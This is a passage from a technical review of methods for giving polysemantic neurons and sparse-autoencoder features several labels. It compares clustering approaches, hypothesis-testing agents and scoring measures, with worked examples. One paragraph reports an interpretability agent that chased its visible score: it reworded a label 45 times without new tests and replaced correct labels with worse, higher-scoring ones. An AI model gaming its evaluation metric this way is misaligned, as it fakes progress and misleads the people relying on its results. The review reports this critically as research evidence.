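With *k* fixed at 5, k-means returns five groups however many concepts the feature responds to. One of the six features in the human comparison responds to units of time, and the explainer mentioned units of time in almost all of its five labels. Here the duplication is easy to spot, and the high similarity score correctly marks the feature as monosemantic. Merging nearly identical labels would also reduce duplication, but it would require choosing a similarity threshold instead of *k*.

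If a feature responds to nine concepts, five groups cannot separate them all, so at least one group must mix concepts, and its label will be partial, over-broad or a list. Some of PRISM's labels look like this. One label for an SAE feature in GPT-2 Small includes International Business Machines and cystic fibrosis. A label for a GPT-2 XL neuron includes the health benefits of avocado, gene normalisation and teriyaki chicken wings. These labels do not prove that *k* was too small, because excerpts with no common pattern would produce them too. The team lists varying the number of clusters as a next step.

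A common way to choose *k* from the data is to try several values and compare the results with a measure called the silhouette. For each item, let *a* be its average distance to the other items in its group and *b* its average distance to the items in the nearest other group. The item's silhouette is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

If a text's average distance is 0.2 to the rest of its own group and 0.5 to the nearest other group, its silhouette is (0.5 − 0.2)/0.5 = 0.6. A value near 1 means the text clearly belongs in its group, and a negative value means it is closer to another group. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, use this method on an image network. They take the 50 image patches that most strongly activate a neuron, run k-means with two, three, four and five groups, and keep the number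 of groups with the highest average silhouette.

This procedure cannot return a single group, because the silhouette requires a second group for comparison. The average silhouette is usually above zero even when the items don't form separate groups, because k-means puts each item with its nearest neighbours. A positive average is therefore weak evidence that a neuron responds to more than one concept.

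Gupta and Kumar try to compare their scores with chance, but the comparison for the silhouette does not work. They apply the same random rotation to all the embeddings, cluster them again, and treat the new silhouette as the chance level. A rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so the silhouette should be the same apart from small differences caused by where k-means starts. A comparison with patches that do not activate the neuron would be more informative. This criticism does not affect the other two measures in their index, which are whether the groups match the dataset's image categories and whether each group has one clearly best name.

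Density-based clustering does not require choosing *k*. HDBSCAN, the most widely used density-based algorithm in this field, finds groups of closely packed items. Roughly, it links items that are very close to each other, then gradually relaxes the distance limit so that groups form, grow and merge. It keeps the groups that last over a wide range of limits and leaves out isolated items. The number of labels can therefore match the number of compact groups of texts, whether a feature has two or nine.

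HDBSCAN's ability to leave texts out of every group changes the result as much as its flexible number of groups does. If a feature's activating texts have no common pattern, k-means still produces five groups and the explainer still writes five labels, whereas HDBSCAN may leave most of the texts unassigned, which is a useful warning that the pattern is missing. However, leaving texts out lowers activation coverage, the share of a feature's activating inputs that at least one of its labels describes, because the explainer writes no labels for texts outside the groups.

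HDBSCAN also requires choosing the smallest number of items that can count as a group. With a minimum of 20, a concept that accounts for 15 of 1,000 texts gets no label. If the minimum is 2, a pair of near-identical advertisements could become a concept. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a minimum of 2, but it clusters short candidate explanations instead of texts. It finds about five groups per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and fewer than 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B.

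The best direct comparison of HDBSCAN and k-means comes from image networks. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) groups a neuron's activations by which units in the previous layer caused them, then splits the neuron accordingly. Replacing HDBSCAN with k-means, with everything else unchanged, made the images that activated each part of a neuron less alike. K-means also scored worse in a vision-language model's evaluation, but slightly better on a test of how well one concept predicts a part's activation. HDBSCAN found a single group for some neurons and left them whole, which k-means with a fixed *k* above 1 cannot do. HDBSCAN's advantage is modest and may not carry over to groups based on the meaning of a text.

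### Texts that are similar for the wrong reasons

PRISM groups excerpts using embeddings that each describe all 512 tokens, but the feature may respond to only a few of them. The groups may then reflect the subject of the excerpts instead of the words that activate the feature. A better clustering method would not fix this, because the problem is in how similarity is measured.

The faceted neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons, for example, might have excerpts from recipes, advice on laying a table, and crime reports about stabbings. An embedding model would place these far apart, and a clustering algorithm would probably put them in separate groups. If the explainer labelled the topics of the excerpts instead of the active tokens, it would write "recipes", "table manners" and "violent crime". The low similarity between these labels would mark the neuron as polysemantic, even though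 "cutlery" describes it completely. The square brackets around active tokens give the explainer some chance of identifying the shared concept, but it receives one group at a time and cannot compare them.

The opposite error, putting two concepts in one group, is also possible. Suppose a feature responds to prices and to the word "however", and both mostly occur in product reviews. The excerpts would be similar enough to end up in one group, and the label might be "product reviews", which misses both triggers and covers a lot of text that doesn't activate the feature. Embedding only the words near the activation would reduce both errors, but it would remove context that some features depend on.

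Grouping short explanations by meaning can still produce overlapping labels. Liu and colleagues give one Llama neuron three labels: the word "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns with notable institutions, and the names of towns anywhere in the world. The third includes the other two. The label from an earlier method was the names of particular US cities, several of them with universities. The three labels may help narrow down what the neuron responds to, but it would be a mistake to count them as three concepts.

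A finer division can still be useful when the concepts are related, because it can add detail to a label that is already roughly right. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) groups the image patches that activate a neuron and gives each group its two best-matching concepts from a fixed list. For one neuron, this produced labels such as "short dense coat", where other methods gave only "dog".

### Earlier methods based on logic

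Before language models could write labels, researchers built them from concepts that people had already marked in a dataset. Network Dissection, a 2017 method, chose the one concept whose marked areas best overlapped with a neuron's strongest activations. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* extended this method to formulas that combined concepts with "and", "or" and "not". It did not need to group the inputs, because one formula could join several concepts with "or".

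There are far too many possible formulas to test them all, so the method uses a beam search. It starts with the ten single concepts that have the highest overlap and extends each with one more concept in every permitted way. It keeps the ten best results and repeats until the formulas reach a maximum length, usually ten concepts. Across the neurons in the last layer of an image network, the average overlap rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten.

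Network Dissection labeled one neuron "bullring", with an overlap of about 0.05. The longer formula joined bullrings, volleyball courts, baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds but excluded football fields, and its overlap was 0.17. The single label was misleading because it named one unusual example of what the neuron detects. The neuron is faceted, since "sports grounds other than football fields" covers nearly everything in the formula.

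In their paper, Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas inspected the formulas for 128 randomly chosen neurons and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. The other 88 neurons fell into three groups. Fifty had formulas whose concepts were obviously related, such as kinds of tower. Ten detected a narrower version of a listed concept, such as water that is not blue. The remaining 28 had formulas that looked like lists of unrelated things, so anyone reading only the formulas would have counted these neurons as polysemantic too. One formula was "cradle or bus or fire escape", but the images suggested that the neuron detected vertical rails, for which the dataset had no label.

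They also applied the method to a language model that decides whether one sentence follows from another. The concepts were common words, parts of speech and the amount of overlap between the two sentences. One neuron was active when the second sentence contained words such as "eating", "sitting" or "sleeping". These activities have little in common, but in the training data such words often appeared in second sentences that contradicted the first. The neuron may therefore have a single role that a list of words does not reveal.

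A beam search can miss the best formula because a concept that overlaps poorly on its own may never reach the top ten. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) devised a search that always finds the formula with the highest overlap, within the usual limits on how formulas are built. When concepts could occupy the same part of an image, 10% to 40% of the formulas from beam search were not the best. Some details of the older formulas therefore came from the search rather than the neuron.

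In the image network, Mu and Andreas's formulas described only the strongest 0.5% of each neuron's activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, covered the rest. They used k-means to divide each neuron's nonzero activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and found a formula of up to three concepts for each range. They preferred k-means to fixed percentiles because a fixed cut could divide one concept between two ranges. With 10 or 15 ranges, fewer than about 30% of the labels were new rather than repeats.

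Some neurons respond to related concepts across the activation ranges. One responds to streets, in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises. But another responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. La Rosa and colleagues also inspected 128 neurons and judged about 85% to be polysemantic, though they warn that this judgement is subjective. Mu and Andreas had found 31% using only the strongest activations. Some increase was inevitable because La Rosa and colleagues used a stricter standard, counting a neuron as polysemantic unless the labels for all five ranges were related.

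The labels for the weakest activations are doubtful. In 93% of neurons, the lowest activation range had the kind of formula that the method also produced for untrained networks, typically a list of colours such as "black or blue or grey". The second-lowest range had such a formula in 37% of neurons. La Rosa and colleagues call these formulas default labels and conclude that the neurons do not detect anything specific at those levels.

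Removing the activations in any one of the upper four ranges changed between 11.6% and 13.8% of the network's predictions, about the same as removing only the strongest 0.5%. This is good evidence that, at least in image networks, moderate activations affect the network's predictions and a label based only on the strongest ones is incomplete.

However, dividing activations by strength does not by itself separate concepts. If Socrates and Los Angeles activated a feature equally, both would fall in the same range, which would need a formula with "or". If Socrates activated it strongly in some texts and weakly in others, one concept would get several labels. PRISM's grouping by meaning could handle both cases, but it can split a concept that appears in texts on different subjects.

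## Finding several labels by proposing and testing explanations

PRISM labels each group of texts once, so a bad grouping leads to a bad label and no later step corrects it. Other methods start with draft labels, use each one to predict where the feature will be active, and rewrite the drafts that predict badly. Some also have a language model write new texts for these tests, which can reveal triggers that the original corpus lacks. Most published results show that revision improves labels, but there is less evidence that it finds the separate concepts of a polysemantic feature.

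### Splitting a broad draft into separate labels

NeuronScope, which Liu and colleagues built for neurons, starts with texts from web pages and chatbot conversations that strongly activate a neuron. From these, GPT-4o writes broad draft explanations that keep every plausible pattern instead of choosing one. It then splits the drafts into single conditions, each a complete sentence beginning "This neuron activates when". HDBSCAN groups these sentences by meaning, and the sentence nearest the centre of each group becomes that group's initial label.

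The last stage rewrites each label in up to five rounds. Each round, GPT-4o receives the earlier versions with their scores and writes eight new ones, and the system keeps the best. The score is the Pearson correlation from Bills and colleagues' simulation test. Here, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned for this task predicts the neuron's activation on texts that the explainer did not receive.

The three draft explanations for one neuron in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B described words about calculation, the start of a comment or line of code, and incomplete or faulty code. NeuronScope's final output had six labels. Three concern comments or the "#" symbol, two concern broken or unfinished code, and one concerns the plus signs that mark added lines in version-control software. None is about calculation, the subject of the first draft. That draft may have been wrong, but if it was right, refinement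 could not have restored the concept, because refinement only rewrites the labels that the grouping step produces.

One of the six labels also mentions empty or oddly placed double curly braces. Elsewhere, the paper uses double curly braces to mark the active tokens for the explainer, so the label probably describes the marking rather than the text. The refinement stage kept this label.

Liu and colleagues tested NeuronScope on four layers in each of three models, using the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer. The table gives averages over the four layers.

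| Model | Labels per neuron | Score without refinement | Score with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.4 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

In individual layers, refinement raised the score by about 0.05 to 0.10. The versions with and without refinement use the same drafts and groups, so they have the same number of labels. The gain therefore measures the value of rewriting labels, not whether several labels are better than one. This comparison also somewhat favours the refined version, because refinement chooses among up to 40 new candidates per label using the same kind of score. The paper does compare NeuronScope with an outside method that writes single labels, but only by printing the two sets of labels side by side for a few neurons.

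Llama's neurons have about twice as many labels as those of the other two models, but they don't necessarily respond to twice as many concepts, because the count includes overlapping labels. For example, the "Rolla" neuron has three overlapping labels, all of which are counted, though "American college towns" might well be a complete label for it. The outside method's label for that neuron lists eight places, including Rolla, Corvallis, Stillwater and Orono, and all eight are home to a public university.

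Refining each label separately does not remove such overlap, because no step compares the finished labels with one another. It can also make a label too narrow. One of NeuronScope's labels for another Llama neuron describes it as activating when "combo" refers to the pairing of Rabadon and Void Staff, two items in the video game *League of Legends*. The outside method described the same neuron as responding to words for combinations and sequences. The narrower label probably comes from one or two texts about the game, and counting it as a separate concept would overstate how polysemantic the neuron is.

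### Testing rival labels with new texts

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) keeps several candidate labels for an SAE feature and runs a separate series of tests on each. GPT-5 reads the ten texts that activate the feature most strongly and proposes four candidates, at least one of which describes what should not activate the feature. For each candidate, it writes a short text that should activate the feature if the candidate is right. The system runs this text through the model under study and measures the feature's activation.

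GPT-5 then accepts a candidate whose texts produce strong activation and rejects one that fails repeatedly. If the results only partly match the prediction, it rewords the candidate and writes a new test. If they contradict the prediction outright, it can keep the wording for now and try a different text to find out why. Before the final description, a review step checks whether each candidate has enough evidence and can trigger two or three more tests. If several non-overlapping candidates survive, the description includes all of them.

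Testing proposed explanations works well against over-broad labels. Neuronpedia describes one feature of Qwen3 4B as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tried sentences with "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the label to "can't". An explainer that reads only activating texts gets no such counterexamples.

The evidence on polysemantic features is thinner. Han and colleagues' example of a polysemantic feature is one that responds to code for thread locking (which stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at once). In SAGE's description, the feature responds to locking code in several programming languages and stays inactive when "lock" has its everyday meaning. The second part usefully limits the first but doesn't add a second meaning. A better example is a feature of Qwen3 4B with one label for "amnesty" and another for "Darmstadt",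 "hamstring" and "Armstrong". The words are unrelated in meaning, but all contain an "m" shortly before "st", so even this feature may be responding to a single spelling pattern.

SAGE's labels were compared with Neuronpedia's on 120 features, ten from each of four layers in three models. Generative accuracy is the share of newly written sentences that push the feature above half its highest activation in the original ten texts. Averaged over the 12 layers, it was 0.59 with SAGE's labels and 0.30 with Neuronpedia's. Predictive accuracy, the correlation between predicted and real activations, was 0.71 with SAGE's labels and 0.64 with Neuronpedia's, although in one layer it was the same for both.

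SAGE's larger gain was in generative accuracy, which does little to expose partial labels. Omitting a concept from a label would lower only the predictive score, where SAGE's advantage is small. Like the generative measure, SAGE's own tests check whether text written from the label activates the feature.

Another limit is that all the candidates come from the ten strongest texts, which may share a single concept, and the test texts depend on the candidates. More candidates would not help much. When Han and colleagues raised the number from 5 to 15, predictive accuracy rose only from 0.648 to 0.667, and the extra candidates were often redundant. (They then adopt ten as the default, although their main set-up specifies four.) Choosing the initial texts from a wider range of activation strengths, as PRISM does, would probably do more to reveal concepts missing from the strongest texts.

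Ma and colleagues, who proposed searching for close negatives, also changed the form of the label and how an explainer revises it. Their labels have separate components in a fixed structure, partly because ordinary labels don't account for polysemanticity. Their explainer works through a tree of revisions, so one draft can lead to several alternatives. They report that both changes improved label quality, and that testing with close negatives exposed biases in earlier methods. In principle, a label made of components suits a polysemantic feature better than a sentence does, because an explainer can correct the part about Los Angeles without changing the part about Socrates.

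Close negatives reappear in a later system, DAFI, by Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*. DAFI has a language model write two sets of texts from a label. One set fits the label and should activate the feature. The other set is close in meaning but falls outside the label, so it should not. If *A* is the share of the first set that activates the feature and *B* the share of the second set that does not, the label's score is their harmonic mean:

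S = 2AB / (A + B)

On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, SAGE scored 78.3% and DAFI scored 91.4%. Both used about 0.8 million language-model tokens per feature. DAFI had an advantage in this comparison because it revises its labels to raise *A* and *B*.

The score also doesn't fall when a label leaves out a concept, because both sets of texts come from the label. The label "Socrates" could get a perfect score without any test texts about Los Angeles. The paper calls *A* "activation coverage", but *A* measures how many texts written from the label activate the feature, not how many of the feature's activating texts the label describes.

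DAFI's standard repairs have the same bias. If too few texts that fit the label activate the feature, DAFI narrows the label. If too many neighbouring texts activate it, DAFI adds exclusions or writes harder test texts. Neither repair would add Los Angeles, even though activity outside a label could equally mean that the label is too narrow.

One of DAFI's tools, short-context probing, might help to find a second concept. It puts every token in the model's vocabulary into a brief template such as "The ___" and records which ones activate the feature. It does not need a corpus, and in two examples it found activating tokens or contexts that the usual texts had not shown. Labels that started from this evidence scored 88.5% after revision, slightly less than the 91.4% for labels that started from corpus texts. Probing is a sensible check for a second concept if a single word can trigger it,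 but it is less useful for a feature that needs a whole sentence of context.

### Deciding when two labels are both right

A method that keeps several candidate labels needs a rule for when to call a feature polysemantic. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) gives an explicit one. Its system, InterpAgent, tests each candidate label on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched texts that should not. It ranks the candidates on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and the size of the difference in activation between the two sets of texts. It calls a feature polysemantic if at least two labels with different meanings are well supported and neither dominates the other. One label dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.

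For one feature of a Gemma 2 model, the two leading candidate labels were "Coding snippets and equations" and "Terms related to medical research and methodologies". Their average ranks were 2.29 and 2.57 among five candidates, where 1 is best, and InterpAgent flagged the feature as polysemantic. The feature may respond to both subjects, but ranks only show how the candidates compare with one another, so two mediocre labels can tie as easily as two good ones. InterpAgent only partly solves this problem by also requiring a minimum coherence score, which a language model assigns. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando observe that all candidates tend to perform alike when a feature is polysemantic or poorly defined.

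The rule can also miss a real second concept. If the feature's activation is 10 on Socrates and 2 on Los Angeles, the two labels might tie on detection and fuzzing, but "Socrates" would score higher on the size of the activation difference. It would then dominate "Los Angeles", and InterpAgent would report a single meaning.

InterpAgent's overall results do not show that revising a label improves it. A revised label ranked above the original for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini wrote the labels, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet, which was tested on only 60 features. However, each original label competed with the best label from each of up to four rounds of revision. If all five labels were equally good, one of the revised ones would come first 80% of the time. Gemini and Claude were close to that rate, and GPT-4o mini was clearly below it. The results could still reflect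 a few large improvements among many changes that made no difference.

Some individual cases are persuasive. For one feature, the original label described expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting. All four revised labels mentioned informal French, which the original had missed. Agreement among revisions is a reasonable sign that a feature has one main pattern, although the same explainer wrote them all and could have repeated a mistake.

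### Lists that are too long

An explainer that prioritizes completeness may list every trigger it finds. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne examined labels for the first 50 features of an SAE trained on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, generated with Delphi, EleutherAI's software for the standard procedure. One label used 89 words to list particular days of the week and expressions for ranges of time. A person took 14 words to describe the pattern, which was information about time in formal announcements of events. Splitting the long label into separate conditions, as NeuronScope does with its drafts, could give a feature with one meaning a label for each weekday.

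Parkhamchuk and Payne judged that 19 of the 50 labels failed in some way. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the feature's inputs when they should have described its effect on the model's output, two were wrong, and three were unclear or too long. Excessive length was therefore a minor problem in this sample. It might be more common in methods that deliberately collect every plausible pattern, but they did not test any such methods in the post.

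A correct list can also score badly. For another feature, a human expert wrote that it activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". Delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'". The expert's label had a detection score of 59% and Delphi's had 97.5%. All three phrases mean "up to now", so the feature is faceted, and the expert's label is more complete if the tests behind it were sound. A perfect judge with the longer label would pick out every text that the shorter one covers. The drop of almost 40 points is therefore probably due more to how the judge applied the longer label than to the label itself.

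The team also built an agent that could read texts from the whole activation range, test candidate labels on new texts and check its own score. They compared it with Delphi and with human experts on 27 features. The agent and Delphi both used Claude Haiku 4.5. The post's summary gives 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi, but the first figure is a detection score and the other two are averages of three scores. The full results allow a fairer comparison:

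| Labels from | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The experts still come last, by a wide margin. Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the experts' labels were better and that the scoring method penalised their detail. This is hard to establish, because the experts wrote their labels to meet the team's own criteria for a good label. But two results support the argument. The three sources have almost the same embedding score, which is based on the similarity between a label and each text instead of a judge's answers. And the expert's label for one feature had a detection score of 30.5%, far below the score of about 50% expected from a label with no useful information. This suggests that the judge applied the label the wrong way round.

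If the judge has trouble with qualified or complicated labels, an agent that can see its score will learn to avoid them. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that their agent's labels became more like Delphi's as they adjusted its instructions. On one feature, the agent tested four theories over five rounds, then reworded its label 45 times in pursuit of a 2% improvement without further tests. In several runs, it reached a correct label and then replaced it with a worse one. A simple script that tried different labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result outperformed both the agent and Delphi. This is another reason to doubt that a high score means careful investigation.

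The feature itself may also limit how well any label can score. The best average was 91.6% for features where a single token supplied at least half of the total activation, and 76.7% for features where no token supplied as much as a tenth. Each group had only five features, so these averages are rough. Polysemanticity is one possible reason for the lower score, but a monosemantic feature for sarcasm would also spread its activation over many tokens.

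*Multi-shot AutoInterp* (2026) reports more encouraging results with agents. Its agents also propose labels, test them on new texts and revise them, but it concentrates on SAE features that are hard to interpret. Prediction accuracy was 7.7% higher than with existing methods. One feature that had looked opaque to the researchers turned out to respond to tokens that express conceptual parallelism. The two results are compatible, since an agent can do little to improve a label such as "The phrase 'so far'" but can help much more with a feature that the standard procedure cannot describe. The parallelism feature also shows that a feature may have a single meaning even when its examples look unrelated. More testing led to one label for it, whereas grouping the texts by subject might have produced several.

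Cost is another reason to save agents for difficult features. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, while Paulo and colleagues estimate that the standard procedure costs about $0.0002. The agent was therefore at least 1,900 times as expensive, although the two figures are based on different language models and prices.

Training the explainer in advance could avoid much of that work. *SAEExplainer* describes an explainer trained on feedback from features' activations, so it learns from many tests before it labels a new feature. In one case, the existing label was "third-person singular verbs", but texts written to fit it did not activate the feature. The trained explainer instead identified the word "Hates" in film titles. As with SAGE's correction involving "can't", the new label is narrower and more accurate, but the feature still has only one.

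## How scoring changes when a feature has several labels

Detection scoring compares one set of predictions with a feature's real activity. A feature with five labels has five sets of predictions, and there are several ways to turn them into one score. In PRISM's benchmark, the same labels score either much better than a single label or no better, depending on which way is used.

### Best, mean and union scores

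The best score is the highest score of any label in the set, and the mean score is the average over all the labels. The union score treats the set as one description. The judge predicts that a text activates the feature if any label matches the text, and precision, recall and F1 are calculated from those predictions. The union score therefore tests the kind of model that Oikarinen and colleagues use, in which a polysemantic neuron responds to one concept "or" another.

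Suppose again that 60 texts about Socrates and 40 about Los Angeles activate a feature, and that 80 of 100 close negatives contain some other name. As single labels, "Socrates" has an F1 of 0.75 and "proper names" has an F1 of 0.71. "Los Angeles" matches 40 of the activating texts and misses 60, so its F1 is 80 / (80 + 60) = 0.57.

| Label set | Best F1 | Mean F1 | Union F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Socrates" | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
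| "Socrates", "Los Angeles" | 0.75 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| "Socrates", "Los Angeles", "proper names" | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

The second set describes the feature completely, but its best score is no higher than the score for "Socrates" alone. Its mean is lower because each label misses the texts that the other covers. Adding "proper names" makes the description worse but raises the mean slightly. Only the union score ranks the complete set first.

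The union has a weakness of its own, which is that it favours long sets. Let *A* be the texts that activate the feature and *U* the texts that at least one label matches. Then

recall = |A ∩ U| / |A|

precision = |A ∩ U| / |U|

where the bars count the texts in a set and ∩ means the texts that two sets share. A new label can add texts to *U* but cannot remove any, so recall never falls. (Recall here is an estimate of activation coverage.) Precision can rise or fall. The new precision is a weighted average of the old precision and the share of newly matched texts that activate the feature, so it drops whenever that share is lower than the old precision. "Proper names" adds 80 texts to *U*, none of which activates the feature, and precision falls from 1.00 to 0.56.

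Precision will be low for a long list of broad labels, but not for a long list of very narrow ones. An explainer that had read the test texts could write a separate label for each activating text, and the union of these labels would have perfect precision and recall without describing any pattern. Testing on texts the explainer has not read prevents this.

Long sets can also lose precision even when every label is correct. If a judge wrongly matches each label to 5% of inactive texts, with independent errors, then in 100 inactive texts one label produces 5 false alarms, five labels produce about 23 and ten produce about 40. Even with perfect recall on 100 activating texts, precision would fall from 0.95 with one label to about 0.8 with five and 0.7 with ten. This discourages long sets, but by an amount that depends on the judge's error rate.

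### Charging for length

The simplest limit is a maximum number of labels, but that may not be enough, because one label can cover several unrelated concepts. One of PRISM's labels for a GPT-2 XL neuron covers rope access, places in Arkansas, probation terms and aid to Nigeria. A limit on the total number of words would be harder to get around. It need not reduce accuracy much, at least for single descriptions. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) wrote descriptions in a compact structured language and found them shorter than ordinary prose and as accurate.

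Another approach is to penalize each word and keep a label only if it reduces the judge's errors enough to offset its length. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, define the description length of an explanation as the number of bits needed to send it to someone else. They used this measure to choose the size and sparsity of SAEs, but it can also be applied to labels. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) gives the general form of the total length, which is the length of the model plus the length of the data once the receiver has the model. For a label set, the total is the length of the labels plus the length of a list correcting the judge's errors.

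In the example with 200 texts, picking one word from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, and identifying one wrong prediction among the 200 takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits.

| Label set | Bits for labels | Errors | Bits for errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Socrates" | 16 | 40 | 306 | 321 |
| "Socrates", "Los Angeles" | 47 | 0 | 0 | 47 |
| "Socrates", "Los Angeles", "falconry" | 62 | 0 | 0 | 62 |
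| "Socrates", "Los Angeles", "proper names" | 78 | 80 | 612 | 690 |

The correct pair has the lowest total. Adding "falconry" would not change the union F1 if no test text mentions falconry, but it adds 16 bits to this total and corrects no errors. A two-word label has to correct at least five errors among 200 texts to be worth including. With 2,000 texts, identifying each error takes about 11 bits, so three corrections are enough. Larger tests therefore justify labels for rarer concepts, which is desirable.

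Ayonrinde and colleagues show that the same penalty rules out an extreme SAE. An ordinary SAE for GPT-2, with 25,000 dictionary items and about 65 active at a time, needs about 1,405 bits per token. An SAE with one item for every possible text of 128 tokens would have only one item active at a time, but naming that item would take about 2,000 bits by their formula. (The paper gives 13,993, apparently because it multiplies two terms that the formula adds.) An explainer that writes a separate label for each text is the equivalent extreme for label sets.

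The complexity penalty can also work as a tie-breaker. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* looks for the least complex explanation that stays above a chosen level of accuracy, which for labels might mean the shortest set with a union F1 of at least 0.9. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) instead subtract complexity from the logarithm of accuracy, and they call an explanation "hard to vary" if no small change would increase the result. For a label set, the obvious small changes are adding, deleting or rewording one label, so an explainer could try each and stop when none increases the result.

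None of these rules defines "short". Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of things an explanation mentions, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that could produce it. These measures can rank explanations differently. Five one-word labels are shorter in bits than one twelve-word label, but they don't mention fewer things. How much each word counts is also partly arbitrary. In the example, "or" would count as much as "falconry", although "or" is much easier to predict.

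A penalty for length also discourages repetition, because five labels about units of time are longer than one but match much the same texts. PRISM's similarity score can also detect such repeats. The evidence for that score has improved since the comparison with a single co-author. For the final version of *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, seven people from outside the project labelled the groups for eight features and rated how similar their own labels were. A feature that PRISM scored at 0.30 got an average rating of 0.40, while two features with high PRISM scores got 0.90 and 0.80.

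### How CoSy tests a label

PRISM uses CoSy instead of detection scoring. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) devised CoSy for image networks. In the original test, an image generator makes pictures that fit a neuron's label, and the neuron's activations on those pictures are compared with its activations on ordinary ones. Several of the same researchers later worked on PRISM and adapted CoSy to text.

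In the text version, Gemini 1.5 Pro writes 10 texts of up to 512 tokens for each label. The controls are 1,000 random entries from Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic texts. The test runs the model under study on all of these texts and averages the feature's activation over each one. This gives a list of averages for the controls, *A₀*, and another for the generated texts, *A₁*.

The first measure is the AUC, short for area under the curve. It is the share of all pairs of one control text and one generated text in which the generated text has the higher activation:

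AUC = Σ 1[a < b] / (|A₀| × |A₁|)

The sum runs over every *a* in *A₀* and every *b* in *A₁*, and 1[a < b] is 1 if *a* is less than *b* and 0 otherwise. With 10 generated texts and 1,000 controls, there are 10,000 pairs. An AUC of 1 means every generated text activates the feature more than every control does, and an AUC of about 0.5 is no better than chance.

The second measure is the mean activation difference, or MAD:

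MAD = (mean of A₁ − mean of A₀) / standard deviation of A₀

For example, if three control texts have activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and two generated texts have 0.3 and 0.5, the generated text has the higher activation in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. The mean is 0.40 for the generated texts and 0.23 for the controls, and the standard deviation of the controls is 0.15, so the MAD is about 1.1.

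The AUC depends only on the order of the activations, while the MAD also reflects their size. This makes the MAD sensitive to a few extreme values. An earlier version of the PRISM paper reported an average MAD of 12.24 for one method, even though its AUC on the same features was only 0.58. The final version instead reports the percentage of features with a positive MAD.

SAE features are exactly zero on many texts, so the AUC depends on how ties are counted. The formula above gives no credit for a tie, whereas the usual AUC, including Oikarinen and colleagues' version, gives half credit. Suppose a feature is inactive on all the generated texts and on 90% of the controls. The formula gives 0 and the usual version gives 0.45. PRISM's published results look more like the usual version, since some average AUCs are close to 0.5 even though fewer than one feature in five has a positive MAD.

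CoSy works well when the right answer is known. Kopf and colleagues tested it on image classifiers' output neurons, each of which stands for one class of object. In one classifier, ResNet18, correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 and random ones 0.47.

Like other tests on generated texts, CoSy does not test whether a label set covers all of a feature's activity. Suppose every text written to fit "Socrates" activates the feature, and so do 10 of the 1,000 control texts. Each generated text then has a higher activation than the 990 control texts that leave the feature inactive, so the AUC is at least 0.99 however many other concepts the label leaves out. Adding "Los Angeles" to the set would barely change the best or the mean AUC.

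Oikarinen and colleagues' test for labels that are too narrow confirms this weakness. The AUC in CoSy's form fell noticeably for only 53% of neurons and the MAD for 60%, compared with 94% for F1. AUC and MAD did detect concepts that were too broad for more than 99% of neurons. But a test on generated texts needs a measure that tolerates missing examples, because some control texts may fit the label by chance and nobody has marked which ones. Oikarinen and colleagues accept this but advise against relying on such measures alone.

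Another test applied the measures to neurons with a known concept, scoring every neuron against both correct and incorrect concepts. A good measure should give correct pairs the highest scores. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing is near 0, ordinary correlation got 0.88, F1 0.81, CoSy's form of the AUC 0.76 and the MAD 0.70.

Good labels are also hard to tell apart from very good ones using the AUC. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) report in *LINE* that the AUC often reaches its maximum, so their system for labelling image neurons chooses among candidate labels by the neuron's average activation.

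### PRISM's benchmark

The PRISM team compared their labels with existing single labels on 60 features from each of four models (59 for GPT-2 Small). The features came from an early, a middle and a late layer. They were neurons in two of the models and SAE features in the other two, including some from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2.

The existing labels came from Bills and colleagues for GPT-2 XL, from the research lab Transluce for Llama, and from Neuronpedia for the two sets of SAE features. The team also tested Output-Centric, a single-label method that takes into account a feature's effect on the model's output. The table gives average AUCs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

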